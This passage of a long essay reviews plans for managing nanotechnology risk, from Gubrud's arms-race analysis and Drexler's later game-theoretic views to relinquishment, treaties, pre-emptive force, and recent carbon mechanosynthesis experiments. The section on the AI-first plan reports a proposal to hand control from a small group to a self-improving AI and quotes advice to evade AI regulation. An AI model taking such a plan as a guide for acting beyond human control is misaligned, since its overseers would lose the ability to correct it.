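Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland developed this worry in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper for the Foresight Institute's fifth conference on nanotechnology. He accepted that assemblers were probably possible and agreed with Drexler that they would upset any balance of power. But he thought that trying to stay ahead would lead towards war.

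Gubrud borrowed two tests of stability from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if a country can gain a significant advantage by building faster than its rival, and a crisis is unstable if a country can gain such an advantage by moving first. He argued that assemblers would make both arms races and crises unstable.

If replicators copied themselves every 15 minutes, a country might turn all its available materials and energy into finished weapons in as little as a day. A rival would fall behind by roughly another factor of two with each generation of copying it missed, so one that started an hour late would be outnumbered by about 16 to 1. Gubrud thought that a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike. Growth would slow only when each side began to run out of materials, so a country that started a day late might face a completed arsenal.

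Even equal forces could be unstable. Each side's machines would mingle with the other's in the oceans and in orbit. As their numbers grew, the distance between enemies would shrink, and so would the time needed to strike. An attacker could send a coded order to strike everywhere at the same moment, and the victim's warning signals could travel no faster than light. Missile submarines had helped keep the Cold War stable because they could hide, but a sea full of tiny sensors would expose them.

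Gubrud expected nuclear weapons to deter attack for some time. Eventually, deep shelters, large numbers of interceptors and insect-sized sabotage devices might protect a country from a limited nuclear arsenal or disable its opponent's weapons. A country that feared this could build many more warheads, perhaps millions.

Gubrud disagreed with Drexler mainly over whether anyone could escape these dangers by winning the race. He expected industries in several countries to develop the necessary methods at about the same time. Arriving early would be very expensive, so even an all-out national effort might gain only a few years. The winner would then have to decide quickly whether to impose a world order that prevented a competitor from emerging. Gubrud doubted that politicians would risk attacking a country with a large nuclear arsenal, or that a democracy would attack even a disarmed power without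 immediate provocation. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use force to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

Gubrud still thought that fear of a decisive lead would be enough to start a race, however unlikely the lead was. The 1991 scenario in *Policy and Prospects* describes a similar fear among countries that are not enemies. Japan, Europe and the United States have been at peace for years, but trade disputes have weakened their alliance. Their military planners keep finding ways for a technologically superior country to make a safe first strike, and defences look "possible in principle, but not in time". The scenario poses a problem for the 1986 plan, in which the democracies were supposed to hold the lead together.

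Gubrud wanted countries to start building an alternative while they were at peace. They would let treaty partners monitor their territory for large stocks of weapons and for the facilities needed to make them. He thought this was feasible because the greatest danger came from the quantity of weapons, which is easier to check than the presence of a single microscopic machine. He also wanted to finish nuclear disarmament, ban weapons in orbit, and settle who owned the resources of the oceans and space before anyone could exploit them. He thought the world would eventually need "an integrated international security system, in effect a single global regime", in which nations would keep their own local laws and customs.

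Gubrud's criticism of Drexler's kind of plan is more convincing than his alternative. By his own figures, a country with no arsenal one day could have a complete one the next, so inspectors would have to notice the start of production and get a response within hours. That might be possible with early assemblers, which he expected to need special feedstocks and facilities such as vats. It would be much harder with later machines that took their materials directly from the environment. He also conceded that the agreements he proposed would require unprecedented cooperation and would tend to collapse if countries kept threatening one another with force.

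### Drexler's later views

In his 2006 anniversary letter, Drexler noted that the Soviet Union, the main opponent in his original plan, had fallen and that the United States was "the unchallenged military power", but he did not use the letter to revise his strategy. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), he wrote that changes in national interests "will call for a ground-up review of grand strategy". He thought nobody could take the future interests of today's rivals for granted. Fourmilab's reviewer found the book so reserved that much of it read like a think-tank paper.

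Drexler now works on the geopolitics of advanced AI at RAND Europe, according to his *About the Author* page. His recent essays are mostly about AI, which he had covered alongside nanotechnology in 1986, and in them he rejects relying on a lead. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), he argues that no country can be confident of winning, because nobody knows what rivals have stolen or developed in secret. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023.

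He also argues that becoming confident of victory could be dangerous, because a country that believed it was losing might attack. It might explode nuclear weapons at high altitude to destroy its opponent's electronics without directly killing people. In 1986 he used much the same argument against a secret crash programme, but now he applies it to any race for dominance.

In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler sets out the choice between two rival powers with illustrative scores. The first number in each cell is A's score:

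| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | +95, +95 | −100, +100 |
| A seeks domination | +100, −100 | Uncertain: perhaps ±100 for each |

Drexler thinks that well-informed rivals who trusted each other would cooperate, since winning everything is worth only five points more than cooperating. They would need that trust because, with these scores, seeking domination is never worse for A. If B cooperates, A scores 100 instead of 95, and if B seeks domination, A faces a gamble instead of a certain loss of 100. Drexler's solution is to change the game by deploying defences so strong that an attack would gain nothing, with enough inspection for each side to see that the other's weapons are defensive.

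This is close to his old idea of an active shield, but rival powers would now coordinate in building their defences. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he suggests that a massive deployment of defensive systems, combined with verification, could prevent anyone from deploying new offensive ones. He also offers a rule of thumb that might apply to his own earlier strategy: "if a strategy calls for subjugating a nuclear superpower, consider less risky alternatives".

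Drexler hopes that growing wealth will make cooperation more attractive. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of resources, so each further gain is worth less than the one before. If a country has half of today's resources and keeps its half as the total grows a thousandfold, its welfare rises by ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units. If it raises its share to 90 percent, its welfare rises by about 7.5 units, less than a tenth more, which is a poor reward for risking destruction. Gubrud was much less hopeful and expected newly accessible resources in the oceans and space to be the most stubborn source of conflict, even between democracies. Drexler accepts that abundance alone does not make anyone secure, because a rival could still use its share to build weapons.

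Policing also remains a problem. Drexler suggests that advanced AI could, for example, monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene to prevent the creation of pandemic organisms. He acknowledges in *Coercive Cooperation* that this level of intervention "immediately suggests dystopian prospects". He hopes to limit the danger by controlling what each side can observe, so that inspectors could detect a threat without learning every other secret.

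Drexler also doesn't ask countries to stop competing now, which he considers unrealistic. They would prepare plans for cooperation and switch to them late, when the risks had become too obvious to ignore. Gubrud had argued that agreement would be much easier before a confrontation developed. Drexler would wait partly for technical reasons. He expects secure software to come first, followed by better methods of verification, then much greater manufacturing capacity, and finally large-scale defences, which depend on all the others. His new plan therefore still has a defence lag. He no longer expects a dominant power to keep the peace during that lag, and relies instead on rivals being too unsure of victory to attack.

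## Rival plans: giving up the research, treaties, pre-emptive force and AI first

Many people shared Drexler's fear of replicators but not his trust in a leading force. Between 1999 and 2007 they proposed other plans, ranging from giving up the research to attacking countries that refused to control it. The plans differ mainly in how easily their authors expected the technology to spread and whom they trusted to hold it.

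### Giving up the research

Bill Joy's essay in *Wired* in April 2000 caused a stir partly because he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company. Markoff (2000), reporting on the essay, called him "an unlikely prophet". Joy feared nanotechnology, genetic engineering and intelligent robots because all three could lead to things that copy themselves. He did not expect shields to be ready in time. He thought the only realistic course was relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous work by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

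Joy left much of this to scientists, who would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath. Governments would check for cheating, much as they try to do with biological weapons but on a far larger scale. He accepted that people might die as a result. In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), the law professor Glenn Reynolds cites a 2001 newspaper report in which Joy suggested that scientists should perhaps stop manipulating genes, even if gene therapy might save a child with incurable cancer.

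Drexler once tried a private form of relinquishment. Reynolds recounts that when Drexler first saw where his ideas might lead, he kept quiet about them, but soon decided that if he could think of them, other people could too.

Freitas and Merkle reply to Joy that a ban would fail and would mainly slow responsible defenders. In support, they quote Reynolds, who pointed out that Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and that German missiles later bombarded London "rather than the other way around". The example is weak because the missiles came nearly seventy years after the law and were the product of a huge government programme, and the law did not stop the British government from funding its own.

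Biological weapons are a better test, and they support only half of the reply. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, notes that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty, which banned such weapons but provided no inspectors. A ban can therefore fail. But the United States gave up the weapons without giving up medical research, and Hughes thinks this research left the country able to respond to an attack. A ban on weapons does not have to stop work on defences. Separating the two would be harder for replicators, because Drexler's plan for developing a shield involved building dangerous replicators to test it against.

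Joy's position shifted. Reynolds cites one account that Joy qualified his call for relinquishment in October 2000, but the 2001 report suggested that he still wanted it. By late 2003 he was saying that people should do whatever they could to "give the good guys a head start", which is close to what Drexler had wanted. Two years later he and Ray Kurzweil, who had opposed relinquishment, jointly condemned the online publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Withholding one genome is a much smaller sacrifice for scientists than giving up a field of research.

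### Narrower bans and an "inner space" treaty

In 2000 Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building "autonomous foraging replicators" from nonliving material. Researchers could still simulate them on computers, and existing recombinant DNA rules would continue to cover engineered organisms.

Freitas combined the ban with monitoring to detect anyone who broke it. Infrared satellites in geostationary orbit, where each one stays above the same part of the Earth, would look continuously for unexplained hot spots and keep a running inventory of the world's biomass. He thought governments could start by extending the satellite systems they were already building to study the climate, and later add direct sampling of land, sea and air.

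Freitas later defended the plan by comparing it to the way societies treat fireworks and explosives. Anyone may buy a highway flare, but most American states allow only licensed professionals to use skyrockets. Only military specialists can legally obtain high-yield plastic explosives, and treaties restrict nuclear explosives to a handful of countries. He expected governments to sort the products of molecular manufacturing in the same way, by how much harm each could do.

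The moratorium doesn't require anyone to stop the spread of knowledge, and it gives up very little, since a manufacturer with a nanofactory has no use for a machine that forages. It would restrain careless researchers, but Freitas conceded that criminals and outlaw governments get around every ban of this kind. Against them he relied on early detection and a defence already in position, so the plan still needs a shield.

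Sean Howard proposed a treaty in his 2002 *Disarmament Diplomacy* paper, *Nanotechnology and mass destruction: The need for an inner space treaty*. The name recalls the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which countries promised not to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. Freitas lists Howard among those whose argument would block all research into molecular manufacturing.

The space treaty is an encouraging precedent in one respect, because governments gave up a weapon that none of them had deployed. But a country has to launch a large rocket to put a bomb in orbit, and its rivals can see the launch. Early research on assemblers would be much harder to spot. Reynolds observed that its main tools were computers and scanning microscopes, and that laboratories often built the microscopes themselves.

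According to Hughes, the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, wanted a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until every safety issue had been investigated and the social effects dealt with. He links such calls mainly to fears about pollution from nanomaterials, the particles and coatings already on sale, rather than to fears about replicators. A supporter of the moratorium told *The New York Times* that the demand "gets people's attention".

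Even some environmentalists had doubts. Greenpeace commissioned a study from Imperial College in London, and Reynolds quotes its conclusion that a moratorium would be "unpractical and probably damaging". The study also warned that governments might impose one anyway if the industry did not regulate itself. The moratorium would have been a poor defence against grey goo, because it would have stopped a great deal of work on materials and medicines to prevent a kind of research that hardly existed.

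### A locked nanofactory

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wanted people everywhere to have nanofactories. Under their 2003 plan, each factory would be a fairly large sealed machine, with no loose assemblers to steal. A central authority would decide which products the factories could make, and restricted design software would let ordinary users invent new ones without being able to design anything dangerous.

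Hughes took up the idea and described the locks. Encrypted software would block tampering, stop anyone from copying the factory's design, and keep the factory from making dangerous substances or devices. Only vetted engineers could see the source code.

Like Drexler's limited assemblers, this plan would give most people little reason to develop their own version of the technology. It assumes that the authority develops it first and that nobody else builds an unlocked factory for a long time. Such an organisation would in effect be a leading force, and its power over the world's manufacturing would tempt others to capture it.

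The locks would also have to hold everywhere. Film companies encrypted DVDs when they introduced them in the 1990s, but by late 1999 programmers were circulating software that broke the encryption. The companies lost some control over copying. The loss could be far greater with nanofactories, because a single unlocked factory could make more unlocked factories.

### Ordinary regulation or a world regulator

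Reynolds compared three policies: prohibition, military secrecy, and modest regulation of civilian research. He had helped to draft the Foresight Guidelines, so he was not a neutral judge. His case against prohibition largely repeats Drexler's, but he also thought that by the time large programmes needed distinctive equipment that inspectors could look for, it would be too late for a ban.

His case against military secrecy draws on the history of nuclear weapons. American law treated some atomic information as "born classified", meaning it was secret from the moment anyone thought of it. In 1953 a prominent scientist who had left the atomic programme wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission to ask for an approved safe to store weapons calculations he had been doing in his own laboratory. He no longer had a security clearance, so he had broken the law by producing the calculations, and the government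 considered him impossible to clear.

Reynolds expected even more trouble of this sort with nanotechnology, because many more people would be able to work on it. He also thought secret research would be less safe, since fewer outsiders would find the mistakes. And he worried that a military monopoly could let a defence department offer secret cures for disease and ageing to its political supporters.

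He preferred the approach governments had taken to recombinant DNA, which combined light rules, export controls, licences for the riskiest work, built-in safety features and strong professional norms. He argued that heavy rules can defeat themselves, citing the American workplace safety agency, which had to meet such strict standards that it had controlled only ten of the many toxic substances in workplaces.

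Reynolds called the recombinant-DNA rules the most successful example of technology control in the twentieth century. They are good evidence that light regulation can prevent accidents without crippling an industry. But Reynolds also wrote that the real problem with nanotechnology was abuse, and the DNA rules reveal little about how to prevent that, since they did nothing to stop the Soviet weapons programme.

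Hughes thought neither relinquishment nor self-regulation would be enough. He wanted international agencies with the power to inspect laboratories, track materials and monitor scientific publications for dangerous research. Countries that broke the rules would face penalties ranging "from economic sanctions to military force". As an example of such controls, he cited a proposal by the biologist George Church. Every DNA synthesiser would carry an electronic locator and be designed not to make dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would sell the machines only to approved laboratories.

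This plan assumes that inspectors can detect the spread of the technology if they look hard enough. Hughes admitted that inspections would have to be more intrusive than nuclear ones, because dangerous research could fit into very small buildings. Yet his history of arms control shows that governments strongly resist even milder inspections. The United States and Russia never accepted "anytime, anywhere" inspections of the nuclear weapons they had agreed to cut. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the biological weapons treaty, partly to protect commercial secrets and its own biodefence research.

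Hughes conceded that his proposal might sound as "quixotic" as abolishing the technologies, but he argued that politics can change abruptly, as it did when the Soviet Union collapsed. That is true, but he wanted the agencies working before any threat appeared, and governments seldom give up this much sovereignty unless a disaster pushes them to.

If the agencies did work, they could become dangerous themselves. Lewis (2009) quotes Drexler, who in 2007 expected advancing technology to make terrorism easy to suppress and thought the great struggle would be to keep the same power from "suppressing too much more".

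### Force against a state that refuses

Hughes would have used force to uphold international agreements. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a powerful country or coalition might have to use it even without broad agreement. The paper covers dangers that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently cripple its prospects. Its rough ranking of causes of sudden extinction puts the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence, and accidental grey goo sixth.

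Bostrom asked readers to suppose that four things were true:

1. A leading laboratory has just built a fairly general assembler.
2. Dangerous replicators will be much easier to build than a reliable defence against them.
3. Designs for such replicators may already be on the internet.
4. Other laboratories will soon have assemblers of their own, because most of the research is public.

In that case, he argued, someone would eventually destroy the biosphere unless the world stopped assemblers from spreading until a defence was ready. He hoped most countries would agree to limit their use of assemblers for a time and accept thorough monitoring. The coalition would first try to persuade any country that refused. If persuasion and pressure failed, it would threaten force and then use it.

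Bostrom wrote that a pre-emptive strike should not be taken lightly, but that in this extreme case "it is a responsibility that must not be abrogated". He regarded a decision to develop the technology without adequate controls as in itself an act of aggression, one that would endanger the rest of the world more than "firing off several nuclear missiles in random directions". He thought the attackers should use no more force than necessary and might owe compensation to the people of the country they attacked. He wanted the public to discuss these questions in advance, because democracies find it hard to act before they have seen a danger, and the first demonstration of this one might leave no chance to respond.

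The conclusion is hard to resist if all four suppositions are true, but no government would know for certain that they were. It would have to rely on intelligence reports about secret laboratories and on experts' guesses about how long a defence would take. The year after Bostrom's paper appeared, the United States invaded Iraq, partly because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. These supposedly included mobile biological laboratories, which Hughes mentions as an example of how small such facilities could be.

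The small size of the laboratories would also make pre-emptive force difficult. Bostrom accepted Drexler's point that nanotechnology would be harder to find than nuclear weapons, and so harder to bomb. An attacker who could not find the laboratories would have to occupy the country and keep searching, which is the kind of conquest Drexler had rejected. Bostrom did not discuss what the coalition should do if the country that refused had nuclear weapons.

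He presented force as a last resort. In the longer run he wanted governments to rely less on their own strength and more on an integrated international security system, much as Gubrud had urged. But the emergency would last until somebody deployed a defence, and nobody knew whether that would take months or decades.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence, did not think anyone could stop nanotechnology from spreading. He argued that if responsible companies slowed down, Saddam Hussein would get it first. In January 1999 he predicted on the Extropians mailing list that "Nanotech's first applications will be entirely destructive" and that grey goo was among the most likely ways for humanity to end. He wanted to build an AI smarter than people before that could happen.

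A later satirical post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, reprints another of his messages from 1999. He thought the most realistic dates were 2020 for an AI able to improve itself to superhuman intelligence and before 2015 for a nanotechnological war. His most optimistic date for the AI was 2006, and his earliest date for the war was 2003. In both cases he put the war first, and he gave humanity no more than a 30 percent chance of surviving.

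On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky announced a plan for AI to win the race against nanotechnology, with a target date of 2010. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which used "Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He would have preferred to finish by 2005. Both years were his estimates of the deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not of the likeliest date for such an AI, and he allowed that both fields might move more slowly.

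The method was to build a "seed AI", which would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Volunteers would write the basic software and share it freely, as they had with Linux. Companies would use early versions to help programmers find bugs, and the money they made would pay for further progress. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit, would begin with one or two full-time developers and eventually run the final program.

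The institute opened in July 2000. In October its website gave a range of 2005 to 2020 for success, with 2008 or 2010 the most probable. By April 2001 a note at the top of the plan described much of it as obsolete, and the institute intended to have a private team design the AI without sharing the work.

Control would have passed from this small group to the AI. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to reach the level "where it can decide what to do next" and have enough power to prevent a catastrophe. He wanted governments to have little influence, and said supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI, "or evade those regulations if they are successful". He thought the project might have to move to Australia or even China.

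By early 2001 he had reduced the argument to a multiplication. In another post to the list, Yudkowsky wrote, "If nanotech, we're screwed", and gave the chance of survival as:

P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group makes its AI friendly)

He uses "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that reliably acts for people's good. If each factor were one half, humanity would have one chance in eight. Under the formula, humanity has no chance if nanotechnology comes first, which amounts to assuming that shields, treaties and guidelines would all fail.

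Bostrom made a more moderate case for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. He wanted governments and researchers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he called differential technological development. He argued that a superintelligence could help design a shield and so shorten the defence lag, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Since people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, he thought it better to face them first.

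Some illustrative numbers show how this works. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of extinction whenever it comes. Nanotechnology carries a 30 percent risk if people face it alone, but only 5 percent if a superintelligence helps them. The chances of surviving both are then:

- nanotechnology first: 0.70 × 0.80 = 56 percent
- superintelligence first: 0.80 × 0.95 = 76 percent

The argument is weakest in assuming that the risk from superintelligence stays the same, because a group racing to beat nanotechnology has less time to make its AI safe. In this example, hurrying stops being worthwhile if it raises the risk from superintelligence above about 41 percent. If nanotechnology alone carries a risk of only 6 percent, that threshold falls to about 21 percent, and almost any loss of care would cancel the benefit. The case for hurrying depends heavily on nanotechnology being both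 dangerous and near.

The deadline at first lowered Yudkowsky's standards. In the 1999 message with the dates, he wrote that the danger was "why I'm not being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept". Two years later he was much pickier, and two of the three factors in his formula concerned the AI's friendliness. He still believed in the race, though one member of the mailing list had questioned it, arguing that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps.

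### What the plans would have cost in 2000

Assemblers did not exist in the years after 2000, so there was no nanotechnological disaster for any of these plans to prevent, but some would have had far greater downsides than others.

| Plan | Who would control what | Assumption about spread | Cost if carried out in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment | Scientists and governments give up dangerous fields | Abstaining can stop it at the source | Potentially huge, since it also covered genetics and AI |
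| Ban on foraging replicators | Governments ban one type of machine and watch for heat | Knowledge will spread, but the worst machines need not | Some satellite time |
| Inner space treaty | Member states give up nanotechnological weapons | Countries will renounce weapons they do not have | Years of diplomacy, and more if it covered research |
| General moratorium | Governments halt all nanotechnology research | A pause will hold while safety studies catch up | Delays to new materials, medicines and perhaps computer chips |
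| Locked nanofactory | A central authority approves products | Nobody else builds a factory or breaks the locks | Almost nothing, since there was no factory to lock |
| Modest regulation | Professions and national regulators set the rules | Nobody can stop it, but most users will be responsible | Some paperwork |
| World regulator | International agencies inspect laboratories and punish violators | Intrusive inspection can detect it | Large budgets and much lost secrecy, with some protection against pandemics |
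| Pre-emptive force | A strong state or coalition coerces those who refuse | Only force can stop the last few countries | Little without an assembler, but possibly a war after a false alarm |
| AI first | A small private group, and then its AI | Nobody can stop it, only outrun it | A few salaries if it failed, and perhaps everything if it succeeded carelessly |

The benefits lost through relinquishment would have depended on where Joy drew the line. If scientists had stopped altering genes in 2000, patients would not now have treatments that edit faulty genes. A general moratorium on nanotechnology could have delayed the messenger-RNA vaccines introduced against COVID-19 in 2020, because they carry their genetic message in fatty particles about 100 nanometres across.

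Pre-emptive force would have done little harm if governments had limited it to cases like Bostrom's example, which begins with a working assembler. But he also counted even a decision to develop the technology without adequate controls as aggression. A government that applied this looser test, and believed that a nanotechnological war could come as early as 2003, might have found a reason to attack a research programme that was decades from success.

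The AI-first plan is the only one of the nine whose author founded an organisation to carry it out. That organisation, the Singularity Institute, had produced no superhuman AI by 2005 or 2010, so it could not test whether one would be friendly.

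## Whether assemblers can be built, and what exists in 2026

Everyone who proposed these plans assumed that somebody could build an assembler, and several expected one within a decade or two. Some chemists had doubted since the 1990s that an assembler was possible. In 2026 a Canadian company reported that it could bond carbon atoms to chosen spots on a silicon surface, two at a time, succeeding in more than 90% of attempts. That answers some of the doubts about Capability, the first step of Drexler's argument. But the company's largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms, and nobody has built anything close to an assembler.

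### Smalley's fingers

The best-known doubter was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He supported nanotechnology in general and had campaigned for a national research programme. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), Smalley asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive and answered "never".

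Smalley pictured an assembler as a robot that holds atoms in its fingers. When two atoms bond, their neighbours shift too, so he argued that full control would take a finger for each atom involved. The fingers would also be made of atoms, and a reaction happens in a space only about a nanometre across, so they would not all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, that an atom might bond to the finger carrying it and not come off.

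Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003. Chemical & Engineering News printed it that December with three more letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced by Baum (2003). Drexler wrote that his designs had no such fingers. An assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms would need no separate grip because they are already bonded to one another. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without extra fingers, so the task cannot require them.

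Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but used it against Drexler. He argued that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make a silicon crystal, steel, or most of the other materials that modern industry uses. An assembler that used enzymes as tools could therefore make little beyond the materials found in living things. Working without enzymes would require "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

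In his second letter, Drexler described a nanofactory that contains no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together and hold them at the best angle while they vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second. The devices would also keep apart any molecules that might react in the wrong way. He expected well-chosen reactions to allow a million operations a second, as reliably as a computer's switches. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the tool or its surroundings, or make something else.

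Smalley made his best objection in his final letter. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, because many atoms have to move in the right way at once. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short". He closed by accusing Drexler of frightening children. Smalley had just read 30 school essays on nanotechnology, and nearly half the students assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

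Smalley's argument about fingers doesn't apply to a design without them. The Foresight Institute went further and treated his remarks on enzymes as a concession that assemblers could work, but he had conceded much less, since he thought a machine with enzyme-like tools could work only in water. He was wrong that enzymes need water. Chemists had been using some of them in organic solvents since the 1980s.

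Drexler and Smalley's letters could not settle how many reactions position alone can control, or how reliably. Drexler had calculations but no working example of his own, and Smalley did not show that any particular reaction on Drexler's list would fail. A 2004 essay in The New Atlantis observed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in the twelve years since *Nanosystems*, but a design can also go unrefuted because nobody has tried to build it.

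### What the official reviews concluded

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published the first official assessment of Drexler's machines, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, on 29 July 2004. It dismissed them briefly and dealt mostly with nanotechnologies closer to use and the possible health effects of nanoparticles. The two academies had found nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest that Drexler's machines were possible, and had seen no interest in them from industry or mainstream scientists.

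Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short study by an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, points out that the academies based this verdict on few sources. They discussed the subject on only two pages, citing the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. Drexler had published in peer-reviewed journals since 1981, so the academies either overlooked those papers or did not count calculations as evidence.

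Congress asked the US National Research Council whether "molecular self-assembly" could make materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules drift in a fluid and stick together where their shapes match, with no arm to place them. The council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in its review of the national nanotechnology programme, concludes that self-assembly already makes both. The committee also chose to consider Drexler's proposals.

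It explained why self-assembly alone would not be enough for very complex products. Simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so errors pile up as parts are added. If each of N parts has a chance p of going in wrongly, the chance of a perfect product is

P(perfect) = (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

With one error per thousand parts, a product of 1,000 parts comes out perfect 37 percent of the time, and a product of 10,000 parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Factories and living cells handle errors by sorting, purifying and checking. An assembler would have to do something similar or make almost no errors.

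The committee found no specific technical flaw in Drexler's machines but would not endorse the numbers. It thought nobody could yet predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency such systems would eventually achieve, or the range of reactions they could carry out. Too few experiments had tested the underlying ideas. Researchers could model the tools on computers but could not make them, and showing that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. The committee recommended funding experiments that could be checked against the theory.

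The committee compared Drexler's work to two other pieces of visionary engineering, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket and the study of "space elevators" hanging from carbon nanotube cables. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. The comparison was fair to Drexler, because in 2006 there was no good way to tell whether his work would turn out more like Tsiolkovsky's or more like the space elevator.

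Drexler's supporters were fairly pleased with the National Academies report. The Foresight Institute's *National academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* describes it as "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC".

Nine years later, Open Philanthropy's study also found no consensus. It drew on conversations with five people, including Drexler and Phoenix, and its author had once worked with Drexler. Most of the five thought that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, expected it to work only for a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, doubted that soft, protein-like machines could ever lead to the hard, dry ones in *Nanosystems*, though he could not rule it out. Drexler's preferred route depends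 on that transition.

### Bonding atoms to silicon

The experiments that the National Research Council wanted use descendants of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a very fine tip over a surface and measures the small current between them. The tip can also move atoms, and in 1990 researchers at IBM used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel. But xenon atoms only rest on the metal and would drift away if it warmed up, so nobody could build a machine part from them.

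Machine parts need strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. In the 1990s researchers in Illinois learned to coat silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and remove chosen hydrogen atoms with an electric current from the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. Researchers in Australia later used the bare spots to embed single phosphorus atoms, and others have since made transistors this way. But the phosphorus arrives in a gas whose molecules hit the surface at random angles. The experimenter controls where a molecule reacts but not which way it faces, and an assembler needs to control both.

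CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has come closest to doing so. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company pay for the work, and the company's scientists include Freitas and Merkle. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. The arrangement of atoms at the end of an ordinary tip is unknown, so they swapped the roles of tip and surface. The moving probe ends in a flat patch of silicon tens of nanometres wide, and the sharp points are molecules standing on the surface below, each used first as a microscope tip and then as a tool.

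The molecule is a rigid cage on three legs. At the top it carries two carbon atoms with an iodine atom as a cap. To add the carbon to the silicon patch, the operators:

1. find an upright molecule from the image it gives of the patch;
2. remove the iodine with a voltage, which leaves the carbon pair ready to react;
3. line up the chosen spot with the molecule and set the voltage to zero;
4. bring the two together, pull them apart and take a new image, going 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time until something changes;
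5. move to a fresh molecule to inspect the result and start again.

In its first test, in 2025, the company used the reactive carbon to pull single hydrogen atoms off the silicon, and 27 of 28 trials worked.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, went on to build structures from pairs of carbon atoms. They removed two hydrogen atoms with voltage pulses to make a reactive site, then pressed a carbon pair into it. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. Their largest pattern was an X of nine pairs. They also added a second pair on top of the first to make a chain of four carbon atoms, then built two such chains side by side. The four steps in building the two chains succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time, so the chance of completing all four was about 70 percent. The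 structures lasted for days or longer at 4 kelvins, just above absolute zero.

The company has also worked on bare silicon, with no hydrogen coating. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same tool was much less predictable there. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom. The researchers then replaced the germanium atom in the tool's cage with carbon, which grips the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvins, about the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence to make an L shape, and to pick off one stray atom that ended up on the surface.

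#### How this bears on Smalley's objections

These results count against much of what Smalley wrote. The reactions happen between surfaces in a vacuum, with no enzyme or liquid. No extra fingers hold the neighbouring atoms, and the tool is not too sticky to release the carbon pair. Once released, the pair tips into the gap beside it without help, because there is a reactive silicon atom there. Drexler had also said that engineers could fix a wrong product by changing the tool or the surroundings, and the company did both.

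But the results on bare silicon look much like what Smalley warned about, that pushing molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction. Very few reactions work so far: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and adding carbon pairs to silicon or to other carbon. Building in diamond, or making a gear or bearing, would need many more.

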